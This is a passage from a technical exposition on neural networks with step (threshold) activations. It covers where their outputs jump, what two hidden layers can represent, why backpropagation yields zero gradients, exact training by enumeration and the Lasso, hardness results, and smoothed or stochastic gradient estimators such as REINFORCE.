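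The output unit's threshold determines which parts of the lines are in the discontinuity set. With a threshold of 1.5, the unit outputs 1 if at least two hidden units do, so the triangle and the three cells across its edges merge. The output changes on the parts of the lines outside the triangle and at its corners, but not on the edges between the corners. With a threshold of 0.5, the discontinuity set is empty, because at least one hidden unit is always on and the network outputs 1 for every input.

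Khalife and colleagues show that a single later unit can output 1 on a collection of cells and 0 on the rest if and only if some hyperplane separates the patterns of those cells from the other patterns. For example, one unit fed by H(x₁) and H(x₂) cannot output 1 on just two opposite quadrants, because that would be XOR or its complement. Several units and a readout can compute either function.

### When a point on a hyperplane belongs to the set

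To decide whether the output changes at a particular point, it helps to record more than the activation pattern. Drammis and colleagues give each input a sign vector, with one entry per hyperplane: + or − for the two sides, and 0 for a point on the hyperplane. With these signs, the condition is exact:

An input p is in the discontinuity set if and only if some input q has a different output and a sign vector that matches p's in every entry where p's is not 0.

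The input q can be far from p. Suppose such a q exists, and consider the line segment from p to q. If zᵢ(p) is nonzero, zᵢ has the same sign at p and q, and because it is affine, it keeps that sign between them. If zᵢ(p) = 0, zᵢ has the same sign at every point after p as it has at q. Every point after p therefore has the same pattern and output as q, so the output jumps at p.

Conversely, if the output is discontinuous at p, there are inputs arbitrarily close to p with a different output. Those close enough to p share all its nonzero signs, so any of them can serve as q.

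In the triangle network, the point (0, 2) has signs 0, +, − and output 0. Every input that matches the + and − signs has x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ > 1, so it lies outside the triangle and also has output 0. The point (0, 2) is therefore not in the set. The point (0, ½) has signs 0, +, + and output 0, but the input (0.2, 0.2) matches the two plus signs and has output 1, so (0, ½) is in the set.

If p lies on the hyperplane of only one unit, the test compares two patterns that differ only in that unit's entry. The point p belongs to the set when the later layers give these two patterns different outputs.

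### Cancellation

Later weights can also remove a whole hyperplane from the discontinuity set by cancelling its effect. For example, the units H(x) and H(2x) both jump at x = 0, but with readout weights 1 and −1 their contributions always sum to zero.

The jumps of two units that face in opposite directions do not cancel completely. The sum H(x) + H(−x) is 1 for every nonzero x, because exactly one of x and −x is positive, but it is 0 at x = 0, where neither is. The sum is therefore discontinuous only at 0, even though it has the same value on both sides. The discontinuity would remain if H(0) were 1, since the sum at 0 would be 2, but setting H(0) = ½ would remove it by making the sum 1 everywhere.

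The sum can have its own value at 0 because the pattern 0, 0 occurs at that point and in no cell. Such a value requires a special arrangement of hyperplanes. If the weight vectors of all the units with zᵢ(p) = 0 are linearly independent, we can move away from p in a direction that makes all their pre-activations negative. We then enter a cell with the same pattern as p, so the output at p equals the output in at least one neighbouring cell. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfy this condition with probability one.

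The pre-activation of a deeper unit can be zero over a whole cell. In the earlier formula for AND, H(H(x₁) + H(x₂) − 1), this happens in the two quadrants where x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs. The outer unit outputs 0 throughout both quadrants, so the network is locally constant at every point inside them. A zero pre-activation therefore indicates a possible boundary in input space only for a first-layer unit.

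### Two hidden layers represent every piecewise constant function

The first layer's hyperplanes restrict where a given network's output can jump, but a network designer can choose them freely. Every threshold network computes a piecewise constant function, and Khalife and colleagues prove the converse, that a network with two hidden layers and a readout can represent any piecewise constant function exactly. The pieces in their definition are convex polyhedra that meet along common faces, and each face is also a piece that can have its own value. One hidden layer is enough if the input is a single number, but not if it has two or more dimensions.

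A network with one hidden layer cannot represent some piecewise constant functions on the plane, because the readout sums terms αᵢH(zᵢ) and each term jumps by the same amount along its whole line. If we merge units that output 1 on the same half-plane and drop any whose weight αᵢ is then zero, the output is discontinuous on a union of complete lines. Khalife and colleagues apply this to the function that is 1 on the unit square and 0 elsewhere, which jumps only on four line segments. The same argument rules out the corresponding function for a triangle. On a number line, the hyperplanes are single points, so the problem does not arise.

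The construction with two hidden layers starts with one closed polyhedron, defined by m inequalities. For each inequality, a first-layer unit outputs 1 if the input violates it. A second-layer unit outputs 1 if all m first-layer units output 0, so the polyhedron takes m + 1 units. The triangle network is nearly the same, with 3 + 1 units, but it tests for strict inequalities and so excludes the triangle's edges.

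For a function with many pieces, neighbouring closed polyhedra overlap on their common faces. The construction therefore also detects the faces, which are polyhedra themselves, and the readout adds and subtracts the detectors' outputs to isolate the interior of each polyhedron. It then multiplies the result for each interior by the function's value there.

If the smallest suitable division of the space has P polyhedra, counting faces of every dimension, this construction uses at most 2P units in the first layer and P in the second. The total of 3P cannot in general be reduced by more than a constant factor, because a staircase function needs a separate first-layer hyperplane for each boundary between two steps.

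If p counts only the pieces of full dimension and is at least d + 1, an exact representation takes at most 3(ep/(d + 1))ᵈ⁺¹ units, where e ≈ 2.718. If errors on a set of zero volume do not matter, p(p + 1)/2 + 1 units suffice. At most p(p − 1)/2 of these define hyperplanes that separate pairs of pieces, one has the constant output 1, and p identify the pieces. The outside of the triangle divides into at least three convex pieces, so p is at least 4. With p = 4, the second bound is 11 units, although four are enough.

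Khalife and colleagues also propose a variant whose readout multiplies the last hidden layer's outputs by affine functions of the input. The boundaries between cells still lie on the first layer's hyperplanes, but the output within a cell can be an affine function of the input instead of a constant. With two hidden layers, this variant can represent every piecewise linear function, including discontinuous ones, which ReLU networks cannot represent.

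### Whether more layers save units

A third hidden layer adds no new functions, but it might allow much smaller networks. Khalife and colleagues consider the function that is 1 when the product of all d coordinates is positive. It has at least 2ᵈ pieces, so their two-layer construction needs exponentially many units, while a network with three hidden layers can compute it with a number of units proportional to d. They left open whether a different network with two hidden layers could use as few.

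For this function, it can. Suppose first that no coordinate is zero, and that d first-layer units detect which coordinates are negative. If s is the number of negative coordinates, d second-layer units can test whether s is at least 1, at least 2, and so on up to d. A readout that starts from 1 and alternately subtracts and adds their outputs gives 1 when s is even and 0 when s is odd, which is the desired function. This takes 2d units. If the first layer also detects positive coordinates, the second layer can detect when a coordinate is zero, and 3d + 1 units give the function exactly.

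This example therefore does not show an advantage for the third layer, and whether another function does is harder to determine. Complexity theorists study a similar question for threshold circuits, which have inputs of 0 and 1 and a threshold on the output. *Every Layer Counts* (2026) reports that nobody has yet proved an exponential gap in size between circuits of depth 2 and depth 3 without restricting the weights. Such a gap was already known for ReLU networks.

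## The weights at which the output changes, and why backpropagation returns zero

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train hidden units to detect useful features, and it soon became the usual way to train multilayer networks. Backpropagation does not need targets for hidden units, which the perceptron rule lacked, because it calculates how strongly each hidden unit affects the output error. It does this by multiplying slopes layer by layer from the output back towards the inputs, so every unit on the way must have a slope. Rumelhart and colleagues therefore used a sigmoid, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1, instead of a step.

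If we keep the step, backpropagation still runs, but it finds no slope for any weight that feeds a threshold unit.

### The zero in the chain rule

Take one hidden layer of m threshold units and a readout:

zᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ,  hᵢ = H(zᵢ),  f = a₁h₁ + … + aₘhₘ + c.

For the loss L = ½(f − y)², the chain rule gives

∂L/∂aᵢ = (f − y) · hᵢ

∂L/∂wᵢ = (f − y) · aᵢ · **H′(zᵢ)** · x.

The factor in bold is zero when zᵢ ≠ 0 and undefined when zᵢ = 0. The size of the error f − y makes no difference, because it is multiplied by zero. Deep sigmoid networks have a milder problem, in which many small slopes multiply to a tiny number. A larger learning rate can partly offset a tiny slope, but not one that is exactly zero.

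Backpropagation still returns zero when the network has more hidden layers. A weight in an early layer affects the output only through the threshold unit it feeds and the threshold units after that, so every term in the chain rule for that weight contains at least one factor of H′.

At zᵢ = 0 the formula is undefined, but the loss may still have a slope there. If aᵢ is fixed at 0, for example, the unit has no effect on the output, and the true slope in wᵢ is zero for every zᵢ. So the loss can jump where a factor in the formula is undefined, but it does not have to.

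The software libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow both return zero as the derivative of their sign functions at every input, including 0, where no derivative exists. Training therefore runs without an error message, but the hidden weights never change. If a programmer writes the step as the comparison z > 0, PyTorch produces true-or-false values that carry no derivative, so backpropagation stops there.

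### What gradient descent still trains

Only the readout weights have ordinary gradients, so plain gradient descent adjusts only a₁, …, aₘ and c, and the hidden units keep their random starting weights. The result is a linear model on m fixed features, each of which indicates which side of a random hyperplane the input is on. If the output unit also has a threshold, as in the network that recognises a triangle, gradient descent adjusts nothing.

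Fitting a linear model by least squares is a convex problem, so gradient descent finds the best readout for the features it has. How well that readout performs depends on the hidden units' starting weights. Suppose the task is XOR and the two hidden units compute OR and AND. Gradient descent then converges to readout weights of 1 and −1, which solve the task exactly because XOR is OR minus AND. If the hidden units instead compute H(x₁ − ½) and H(x₂ − ½), they only copy the inputs. The best readout then outputs ½ for all four inputs, and further training doesn't improve it.

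### The hyperplanes in weight space

For a single unit, each training input defines one hyperplane of weights at which the unit's output changes. A multilayer network also has only finitely many such hyperplanes, even though the inputs to its later layers depend on the weights.

For a fixed input x, the first-layer pre-activation zᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ is a linear function of θ, the list of all weights and biases. Since bᵢ has coefficient 1, this function is not identically zero, so each first-layer unit defines a hyperplane zᵢ = 0 in the space of θ.

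A later unit computes z = v·h + c, where h is the binary vector it receives. Because h depends on the earlier weights, z is not linear in θ as a whole. But if m units feed this unit, h can take at most 2ᵐ values, and for each value v·h + c = 0 defines a hyperplane in the space of the unit's own weights and bias.

Suppose θ lies on none of these hyperplanes. No first-layer pre-activation is then zero, so the first layer's pattern survives any small enough change in θ. The second layer keeps receiving the same binary vector, its pre-activations are not zero either, and so on up to the last layer. With the readout held fixed, the output is therefore locally constant at θ. The discontinuity set for x lies in the union of at most

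m₁ + m₂·2^(m₁) + … + mₖ·2^(mₖ₋₁)

hyperplanes, where m₁, …, mₖ are the widths of the layers of threshold units.

The triangle network has three hidden units, each with two weights and a bias, and an output unit with three weights and a bias, which makes 13 parameters. For one training input, the first layer contributes 3 hyperplanes in this 13-dimensional space and the output unit contributes 2³ = 8, for a total of 11. For 100 different inputs, the first layer contributes 300 and the output unit still contributes 8, because all inputs share the same eight binary vectors, for a total of 308.

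A finite union of hyperplanes has zero volume, so for every finite training set, the gradient of the empirical loss with respect to the hidden weights exists and is zero at almost every θ. With probability one, initial weights drawn from a normal distribution lie on none of the 308 hyperplanes, so gradient updates never change the hidden weights.

The distance from θ to the nearest hyperplane is the smallest change in the weights and biases that can change a unit's output. For the input (0.2, 0.2), the triangle network's hidden pre-activations are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The distance from θ to a first-layer hyperplane is |zᵢ|/√(|x|² + 1), which is 0.2/√1.08 ≈ 0.19 for the first two units. If the output unit has weights 1, 1, 1 and bias −2.5, its nearest hyperplane is 0.25 away. Any change to the 13 weights and biases with Euclidean length below 0.19 therefore leaves the output for this input at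 1.

### Which weights belong to the discontinuity set

The union of hyperplanes is an upper bound, as it was in input space, and the exact condition has the same form:

For a fixed input and readout, the output is discontinuous at θ if and only if some θ′ gives a different output and lies on the same side as θ of every hyperplane that does not contain θ.

The earlier proof still applies because each hyperplane is the zero set of a linear function of θ, and the signs of these functions determine each unit's output in turn.

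In the triangle network with input (0.2, 0.2), lowering the first hidden unit's bias to −0.2 makes its pre-activation exactly 0. The network then outputs 0, but any increase in that bias restores the output 1, so these weights are in the discontinuity set. If we also lower the second unit's bias to −1, that unit outputs 0, and the output unit's sum stays below its threshold whatever the first unit outputs. These weights are on the first unit's hyperplane but not in the discontinuity set.

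If the readout weights vary too, the output can take infinitely many values, and at some points it is continuous but has no derivative. The product a·H(z) is continuous where a = 0 and z = 0 because the jump in H is multiplied by a weight close to 0. It has no derivative there because it rises at the same rate as a when a and z increase together, but stays at 0 when a increases and z decreases. This is a kink like a ReLU's, but it occurs only where a readout weight is exactly zero.

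*Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks* (Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) proves a much more general theorem. For any dataset and any analytic loss function, the empirical loss is analytic at almost all weights if the activation function is piecewise analytic, meaning that a power series describes each piece near every point. The sigmoid, the ReLU and the step, whose pieces are constants, all qualify.

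This does not follow just from each unit being well-behaved almost everywhere. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar point out that a function of two variables may be badly behaved only on one line, and another function may send all its inputs to that line, so that their composition is badly behaved everywhere. Threshold networks come close to this case, because a later unit can have a pre-activation of zero over a whole region of inputs. But the unit also has its own weights, and almost any change in them makes the pre-activation nonzero. The proof uses this property one layer at a time.

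The theorem shows that, for almost all learning rates, a gradient descent step does not map a set of positive volume to a set of zero volume. Other researchers had assumed this when proving that gradient descent avoids saddle points, which are points of zero gradient that are not minima. If a network's output has a threshold, the property is trivially true, because the gradient is zero at almost every θ and the step leaves θ in place there. Avoiding saddle points therefore does not help to train such a network.

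### Varying the input and the weights together

The set of points where the output jumps also has zero volume in the joint space of inputs and weights, (x, θ). A first-layer boundary is curved in this space because wᵢ·x + bᵢ multiplies inputs by weights. But for any x and wᵢ, only one bias satisfies bᵢ = −wᵢ·x, so the boundary has zero volume. The later units contribute the same hyperplanes as before, which also have zero volume.

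For every input, the weights at which the output jumps have zero volume. The corresponding statement for a fixed θ, that the inputs x with (x, θ) in the joint set have zero volume, has exceptions. For example, a first-layer unit with w = 0 and b = 0 outputs 0 for every input, but the slightest increase in b changes its output to 1. If later layers pass this change on, every input paired with this θ belongs to the joint set. The set of such θ has zero volume.

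*Regime Change Hypothesis* (Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) states that for ReLU networks, for almost every θ, and then for almost every input, all sufficiently small changes in the weights preserve the activation pattern. The layer-by-layer argument above gives the same conclusion for threshold networks.

In a threshold network, a change in the hidden weights that preserves the pattern has no effect on the output. In a ReLU network, the output can change even while the pattern stays the same. Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability*, describe this change using the product of the weights along each path through the network. If a path starts at a hidden unit, the product also includes that unit's bias. For most inputs, a small change in the weights changes the output by a fixed linear function of the changes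 in these products.

ReLU training uses this freedom heavily. Pérez-Corral and colleagues tracked several kinds of networks during training and found that changes in activation patterns subsided about three times earlier than changes in the weights, so late training mostly adjusted weights within settled patterns. The hidden layers of a threshold network, by contrast, can learn only by changing patterns.

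### When exact ties are common

The zero-volume argument assumes that nothing forces the weights onto a hyperplane. Some common choices do.

If all weights and biases start at zero, θ lies on every hyperplane. All hidden units output 0, so the constant c is the only readout parameter with a nonzero gradient. If the software returns zero for H′(0), training ends with a network that outputs the average target for every input. The perceptron rule works from the same starting point because it uses the error rather than the slope.

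Many programs start with random weights but set the biases to zero. An all-zero input, such as a completely black image, then gives every first-layer unit a pre-activation of exactly 0. Likewise, if every step unit in one layer outputs 0, every unit in the next layer has a pre-activation of 0. For a nonzero input, three first-layer units with symmetric random weights all output 0 with probability 1 in 8.

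Ties are most frequent in networks whose weights and signals are all +1 or −1. The argument about volume has no force here, because the possible weight vectors are a finite set of points, which has zero volume to begin with. A unit with n inputs and no bias adds up n products, each +1 or −1, and z is 0 when exactly half of them are positive. If the products are independent and both signs are equally likely, the probability of a tie is

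C(n, n/2) / 2ⁿ

for even n. This is 6/16, or 37.5%, for 4 inputs and about 8% for 100 inputs. It falls only in proportion to 1/√n, so it is still 0.8% for 10,000 inputs.

The sign function's value at zero therefore matters in such a network. In a layer of 100 units with 100 inputs each, about eight units would have z = 0 for a typical input. PyTorch's sign function returns 0 for them, which adds a third value to signals that should have only two. An odd number of inputs avoids the problem. With 100 inputs, z is always even, so adding a fixed bias of ½ also keeps it from being zero.

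### Exact training by enumeration

The plateaus that stop gradient descent also make exhaustive search possible. The loss depends on the hidden weights only through the patterns of hidden-unit outputs they produce on the training inputs. There are finitely many such patterns, so a computer can in principle try them all.

Khalife and colleagues give an algorithm that does this for any number of layers. For each first-layer unit, it chooses one way a hyperplane can divide the training inputs. For each later unit, it chooses one way a hyperplane can divide the binary vectors the unit might receive. These choices fix the last hidden layer's output for every training input, so only the readout weights remain to be found, which is a convex problem if the loss is convex. The algorithm tries every combination of choices and keeps the best. The result is a global optimum because every network of the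 given shape matches one of these combinations on the training data.

For N training inputs with d coordinates each, the number of combinations grows as

N^(d·m₁) · 2^(m₁²m₂ + … + mₖ₋₁²mₖ).

The total running time is this times a polynomial in N, the widths and the number of digits of accuracy. If the loss is the absolute error, the last step is a linear program and the answer is exact.

A network like the triangle network has three hidden units, one unit in a second layer, and points in the plane as inputs. One line can divide 20 points in general position in 382 ways, and a threshold unit can compute 104 different functions of three binary inputs. The algorithm therefore examines 382³ × 104, or about 5.8 billion, combinations. For 100 points, Cover's formula gives 9,902 divisions, and the number of combinations rises to about 10¹⁴. Examining them at a million per second would take about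 three years. That number is still far smaller than the 2³⁰⁰ patterns that three units could produce on 100 inputs if geometry did not restrict them.

Five times as much data therefore multiplies the work by about 17,000, which is close to 5⁶ because the exponent d·m₁ is 6. For images of 28 × 28 pixels, d is 784, so each first-layer unit adds 784 to the exponent.

Khalife and colleagues bound the number of divisions by 2C(N, d), which is slightly too small. For three points in the plane, it gives 6, but there are 8 divisions. Cover's formula, used above, grows at the same rate in N, so the error does not affect the running time.

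### A convex problem with one variable per pattern

Trying every combination of units is wasteful if the network may have many units. *Globally Optimal Training of Neural Networks with Threshold Activation Functions* (Ergen, Gulluk and colleagues, 2023) instead lists the patterns that one unit can produce and selects among them with the readout weights.

The analysis starts from a network with one hidden layer, in which unit j outputs sⱼ instead of 1 when it is active and has the readout weight aⱼ. The loss includes weight decay, a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squares of all the weights. Shrinking a threshold unit's incoming weights by a common factor does not change its output, so the penalty on those weights can be made as small as we like. The scale sⱼ and the readout weight aⱼ affect the network's output only through their product. For a given product, (λ/2)(sⱼ² + aⱼ²) is smallest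 when sⱼ and aⱼ have the same absolute value, where it equals λ|sⱼaⱼ|.

Now let D be a table with a row for each training input and a column for each of the P patterns that one unit can produce on those inputs. Training becomes the problem of finding P numbers u that minimise

½|Du − y|² + λ(|u₁| + … + |u_P|).

This is the Lasso, a standard method in statistics. It is convex, and its penalty tends to set most of the numbers to exactly zero. Each nonzero number is the readout weight of one hidden unit. Ergen and colleagues prove that an optimal solution needs at most N + 1 nonzero numbers, and that a network with at least that many units has the same minimum loss as the Lasso.

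Their example data are the points −1, 0 and 1 on a line. One unit with a bias can produce the patterns 000, 001, 011, 111, 110 and 100, but not 010 or 101. If the targets are 0, 1, 0, the difference 011 − 001 fits them exactly, which corresponds to the network H(x + ½) − H(x − ½). No exact fit has a smaller sum of absolute readout weights, so this network is a solution when the penalty is very small.

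For 100 points in the plane, the Lasso has 9,902 variables, whereas the enumeration for three units had 9,902³ choices in its first layer alone. But the Lasso finds the best network with as many units as it needs, up to 101, and we can't limit it to three. Its computation time also grows quickly with the dimension. Ergen and colleagues put it at about N³ʳ, where r is the number of independent directions in the data, including the constant input for the bias. *The Convex Landscape of Neural Networks* (Ergen and Pilanci, 2023) treats ReLU networks in a similar way, and there too an exact solution takes exponential time in the worst case if r is unbounded.

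At the other extreme, r may be as large as N, so that one unit can produce all 2ᴺ patterns. With at least N + 2 units, the problem then has a simple solution in which the outputs equal the targets, except that the largest positive targets are lowered to a common level and the most negative ones are raised to another. If the penalty is not too large, these changes total λ for the positive targets and λ for the negative ones. Many different hidden weights produce these outputs on the training data, so the training loss can't be used to tell which of them will do well on new data. Ergen and colleagues choose between them by rules of thumb, such as taking the hyperplane with the widest margin.

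They extend the Lasso to deeper networks, where the list of patterns is longer. In the example with three points, two first-layer units followed by another threshold unit can produce all eight patterns. They also state that an L-layer network can produce every pattern once some layer has about √N/L units. This cannot be true of all data, because if N points on a line have targets that alternate between 0 and 1, the output must change N − 1 times, which takes N − 1 first-layer units at any depth.

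### Experiments with random hidden units

Listing all patterns is impossible for most real datasets, so Ergen and colleagues approximate the Lasso in those cases. They draw hidden weights at random, record the patterns these weights produce and fit only the readout. Plain gradient descent on a threshold network trains the same kind of model, but without the penalty that keeps the readout sparse.

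They compared it on 13 datasets with four methods that train the hidden weights by replacing H′ with a nonzero derivative, including the identity surrogate. All the networks had one hidden layer. The random hidden units had the highest test accuracy on 9 datasets, counting ties, and were the fastest to train on 11. On data from CIFAR-10, they reached 81.6% in 8.9 seconds, and the identity surrogate reached 81.0% in 83.5 seconds. (The networks have a single output, so these are not the usual ten-class scores.) On a tic-tac-toe dataset, their accuracies were 98.0% and 95.4%, respectively. On data about *Titanic* passengers, the random units did worse than all four alternatives, reaching 77.8% compared with 79.6% for the best.

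Several of these differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The experiment still shows that fixed random units are a serious baseline for small networks. A method for training hidden threshold units should do better than leaving them at their random values, and on most of these datasets the four methods did not. The experiment does not show how far the random units fall short of the true optimum. Synthetic datasets small enough for the exact problem to be solved are more informative about this, and on them the convex method reached a lower training loss than the best of five runs of each alternative.

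### Why exact training does not scale

Both exact methods take polynomial time only if the input dimension, or the rank of the data, stays fixed. There are strong reasons to think no method avoids this restriction.

For one unit, a linear program can quickly decide whether some weights classify every training input correctly, but Khalife and colleagues point out that finding the weights with the fewest errors is NP-hard when the dimension can grow. A polynomial-time method for this problem would give one for every problem in NP, which most researchers believe is impossible.

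Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1992 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with two hidden threshold units and a threshold output unit can classify a given set of binary inputs correctly. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) restates this theorem. The network has only three units, so the difficulty comes from the growing number of inputs.

Training is also hard when the dimension is fixed instead of the width. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (2023) shows that, even for points in the plane, it is NP-hard to decide whether a given number of hidden threshold units can fit the data exactly. The proof translates a logic problem with p clauses and q variables into a set of points for 2(p + q) units, which work in pairs to mark out stripes in the plane. Khalife and colleagues had asked whether an algorithm could run in time polynomial in both the amount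 of data and the size of the network, and this result rules that out unless P = NP.

A perfect fit to N different inputs is easy to find when the layer has at least N − 1 units. There is always a direction along which no two inputs coincide, and N − 1 units can place one boundary between each pair of neighbours along it. With a suitable readout, these units fit any targets. The hard cases are networks with fewer units.

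None of these hardness results depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI announced a refutation of the hypothesis on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later, with a proof in the Lean proof checker. Researchers had often used the hypothesis to argue for more precise lower bounds, and those arguments no longer stand. The refutation has no practical effect on training. According to Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

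NP-hardness concerns the worst case and does not explain why gradient descent fails on threshold networks in particular. *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (2018) proves that training a ReLU network with two hidden layers is also NP-hard, yet gradient methods train ReLU networks well in practice.

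## Nonzero gradients from steep sigmoids, noise and averaging

Gradient descent can train the hidden weights of a threshold network if it follows the slope of a smoother function. Researchers have found three such functions, in roughly this order: the loss of networks with sigmoids instead of steps, the expected loss of units with random outputs, and the average loss over a continuous distribution of inputs. Each has a true, nonzero gradient, but none is the threshold network's empirical loss.

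### Sigmoids that approach the step

The usual sigmoid is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Its steeper versions, σ(βz), approach H(z) at every z except 0 as the steepness β grows. (At 0 they all equal ½.) The slope of σ(βz) is

β · σ(βz) · (1 − σ(βz)),

which has its peak, β/4, at z = 0.

| β | Slope at z = 0.5 | Slope at z = 0 | Width of the rise from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.235 | 0.25 | 4.4 |
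| 10 | 0.066 | 2.5 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 25 | 0.044 |

As β goes to infinity, the slope approaches zero at every z except 0, where it grows without limit. The β that gives the largest slope depends on z. For z = 0.5, it is about 3, which gives a slope of about 0.45.

In the earlier one-weight problem, where z = w − 1 and the output should be 1, gradient descent on the step's loss never left w = 0. If σ(βz) replaces the step and the learning rate is 1, gradient descent moves w past 1, where a step unit gives the right answer. This takes seven updates with β = 1, more than 200 with β = 10, and about 10³⁹ with β = 100.

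One compromise is to start with a low β and raise it during training. *Training Quantised Neural Networks with STE Variants* describes Whetstone, a 2019 method that does this to turn a conventional network into a spiking one, sharpening the layers nearest the input first. Raising β has the same effect as scaling up a unit's weights and bias by the same factor, so sigmoids can also steepen without a schedule if the network's weights grow.

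Replacing σ(βz) with the step after training changes the unit's output by less than e^(−β|z|), which is under 0.01 if β|z| is above 4.6. The replacement does little harm if no pre-activation on the data is close to zero.

### The step's derivative as a delta function

The slope curve of σ(βz) gets taller and narrower as β grows, but the area under it is always 1, because the sigmoid always rises from 0 to 1. If we multiply this slope by a bounded continuous function g(z) and integrate, nearly all of the result comes from z near 0 when β is large, and the integral approaches g(0). This limit defines the Dirac delta, δ:

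∫ δ(z) g(z) dz = g(0).

In this sense the derivative of H is δ. It is useful for training when there is something to integrate over, such as random noise or a distribution of inputs.

### Units with random outputs

Suppose we add a random number η to the pre-activation, so that a unit outputs 1 when z + η > 0. If η has a probability density q that is symmetric around 0, the unit outputs 1 with probability

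p(z) = P(η > −z),

and the slope of p is q(z). The delta function gives the same answer, since ∫ δ(z + η) q(η) dη = q(−z) = q(z).

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that such a unit is equivalent to one that computes p(z) and then outputs 1 with that probability. If the noise has a logistic distribution with scale 1/β, p(z) is exactly σ(βz). As β grows, the noise disappears and the unit becomes an ordinary threshold unit, as Gygax and Zenke (2024) note in *Elucidating the Theoretical Underpinnings of Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*.

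In a network of noisy units, the expected loss for one input is the sum, over all activation patterns, of each pattern's probability times its loss. The probabilities are products of smooth functions of the weights, so the expected loss is smooth even though every unit outputs only 0 or 1. Computing the sum directly is impractical for large networks because m units have 2ᵐ patterns.

The expected loss of a noisy network differs from the loss of a sigmoid network. Suppose the desired output is ½ and the loss is (y − ½)². A sigmoid unit with z = 0 outputs ½ and has zero loss, but a noisy unit outputs 0 or 1 and always has a loss of ¼. Shekhovtsov, Yanush and Flach found the same gap on CIFAR-10 in *Path Sample-Analytic Gradient Estimators for Stochastic Binary Networks* (2020). They trained a smooth network in which each unit passed on its average output. Its loss fell very low, while the expected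 loss of the corresponding noisy network stalled or rose.

### Estimating the gradient from one run

Take one noisy unit with p = σ(z), and let ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ be the losses that result when it outputs 1 and 0. The expected loss is pℓ₁ + (1 − p)ℓ₀, and the gradient of p in the weights is p(1 − p)x, so the gradient of the expected loss is

p(1 − p)(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀) x.

Computing this takes two runs, one for each output. Williams showed how to estimate it from one. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

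∇(expected loss) = P(1) · ℓ₁ · ∇ln P(1) + P(0) · ℓ₀ · ∇ln P(0),

which is the average of ℓ · ∇ln P(y) over the unit's random output y. For the sigmoid, ∇ln P(1) = (1 − p)x and ∇ln P(0) = −px. One formula, (y − p)x, covers both. If the unit outputs y and the network then has loss ℓ, the estimate is therefore

ℓ · (y − p) · x.

It equals ℓ₁(1 − p)x with probability p and −ℓ₀px with probability 1 − p, and its mean is the exact gradient above.

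Williams named the rule REINFORCE and stated it for increasing a reward instead of reducing a loss. Statisticians call ∇ln P(y) the score, so the rule is also called a score-function estimator. Each unit uses its own y, p and x, but all units use the same ℓ. The rule therefore doesn't need the separate target for each hidden unit that the perceptron rule needs, or the slope through the threshold that backpropagation needs.

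The drawback is high variance. Suppose p = ½, x = 1, ℓ₁ = 10 and ℓ₀ = 11. The true gradient is −0.25, but the estimate is 5 when the unit outputs 1 and −5.5 when it outputs 0. We would have to average about 440 runs to reduce the standard error to 0.25, the magnitude of the gradient.

Subtracting a constant b, called a baseline, from the loss does not change the mean of the estimate, because y − p averages to zero. With b = 10.5, both outcomes give an estimate of −0.25, so the variance is zero.

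A constant baseline cannot do this in a larger network. Let 101 independent units each output 1 with probability ½, and let the loss be the number of units that output 1. The gradient with respect to each unit's bias is 0.25. Even with the best constant baseline, 50.5, a unit's estimate has a standard deviation of 2.5, because the other 100 units also change the loss at random. Williams reported that the rule was generally very slow even when it succeeded, although a baseline computed from recent rewards could speed it up greatly.

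### Why the slopes of the samples average to zero

Differentiating the loss with the noise held fixed and averaging the slopes over many draws does not give a useful gradient. For any fixed η, the output H(z + η) has slope zero unless z + η is exactly 0, which happens with probability zero. The slopes therefore average to zero, even though the average output has slope q(z).

The slope is lost if we differentiate each draw before averaging. With logistic noise of scale 1 and z = 0, increasing z by h = 0.01 changes the output in about 0.25% of draws. The difference quotient is 1/h = 100 in those draws and 0 in the rest, so its average is about 0.25, the correct slope. With h = 0.001, the quotient is 1,000 in about 0.025% of draws, which again averages to about 0.25. As h shrinks, nonzero quotients become rarer and larger in proportion. If we instead take the limit h → 0 separately for each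 draw, the quotient goes to 0 with probability 1, so the average of the limits is 0.

Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, a study of robot simulators, where contacts between objects make outcomes jump. They point out that the sampled slopes are all zero, so their variance is also zero and doesn't reveal the error. Averaging the sampled slopes does give the right answer for a ReLU, which is continuous and has bounded slopes.

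A steep sigmoid σ(βz) also has the correct average slope, but a small sample can easily miss it. With β = 100 and normal noise of standard deviation 1 added at z = 0, only 1.8% of draws land in the band that contains four-fifths of the sigmoid's rise, so about 84% of batches of ten draws miss the band entirely. Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias", because the estimate looks precise but is wrong.

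It is less clear how much this effect matters in practice. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, reproduced it with a steep sigmoid and designed a statistical test that detects it. But they got strong results on standard robot-control tasks without such a test, by combining sampled slopes with REINFORCE estimates at each time step and giving more weight to whichever had the lower measured variance. This result may not carry over to threshold networks, because the simulators for those tasks are smooth over much of their range, while a threshold network has no smooth stretches with useful slopes.

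### Estimators with less variance

*Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* (2026) describes a popular baseline that does not have to be chosen in advance. We run the network several times and, for each run, use the average loss of the other runs as the baseline. For one unit and two runs, the estimate simplifies to

½(ℓ − ℓ′)(y − y′)x,

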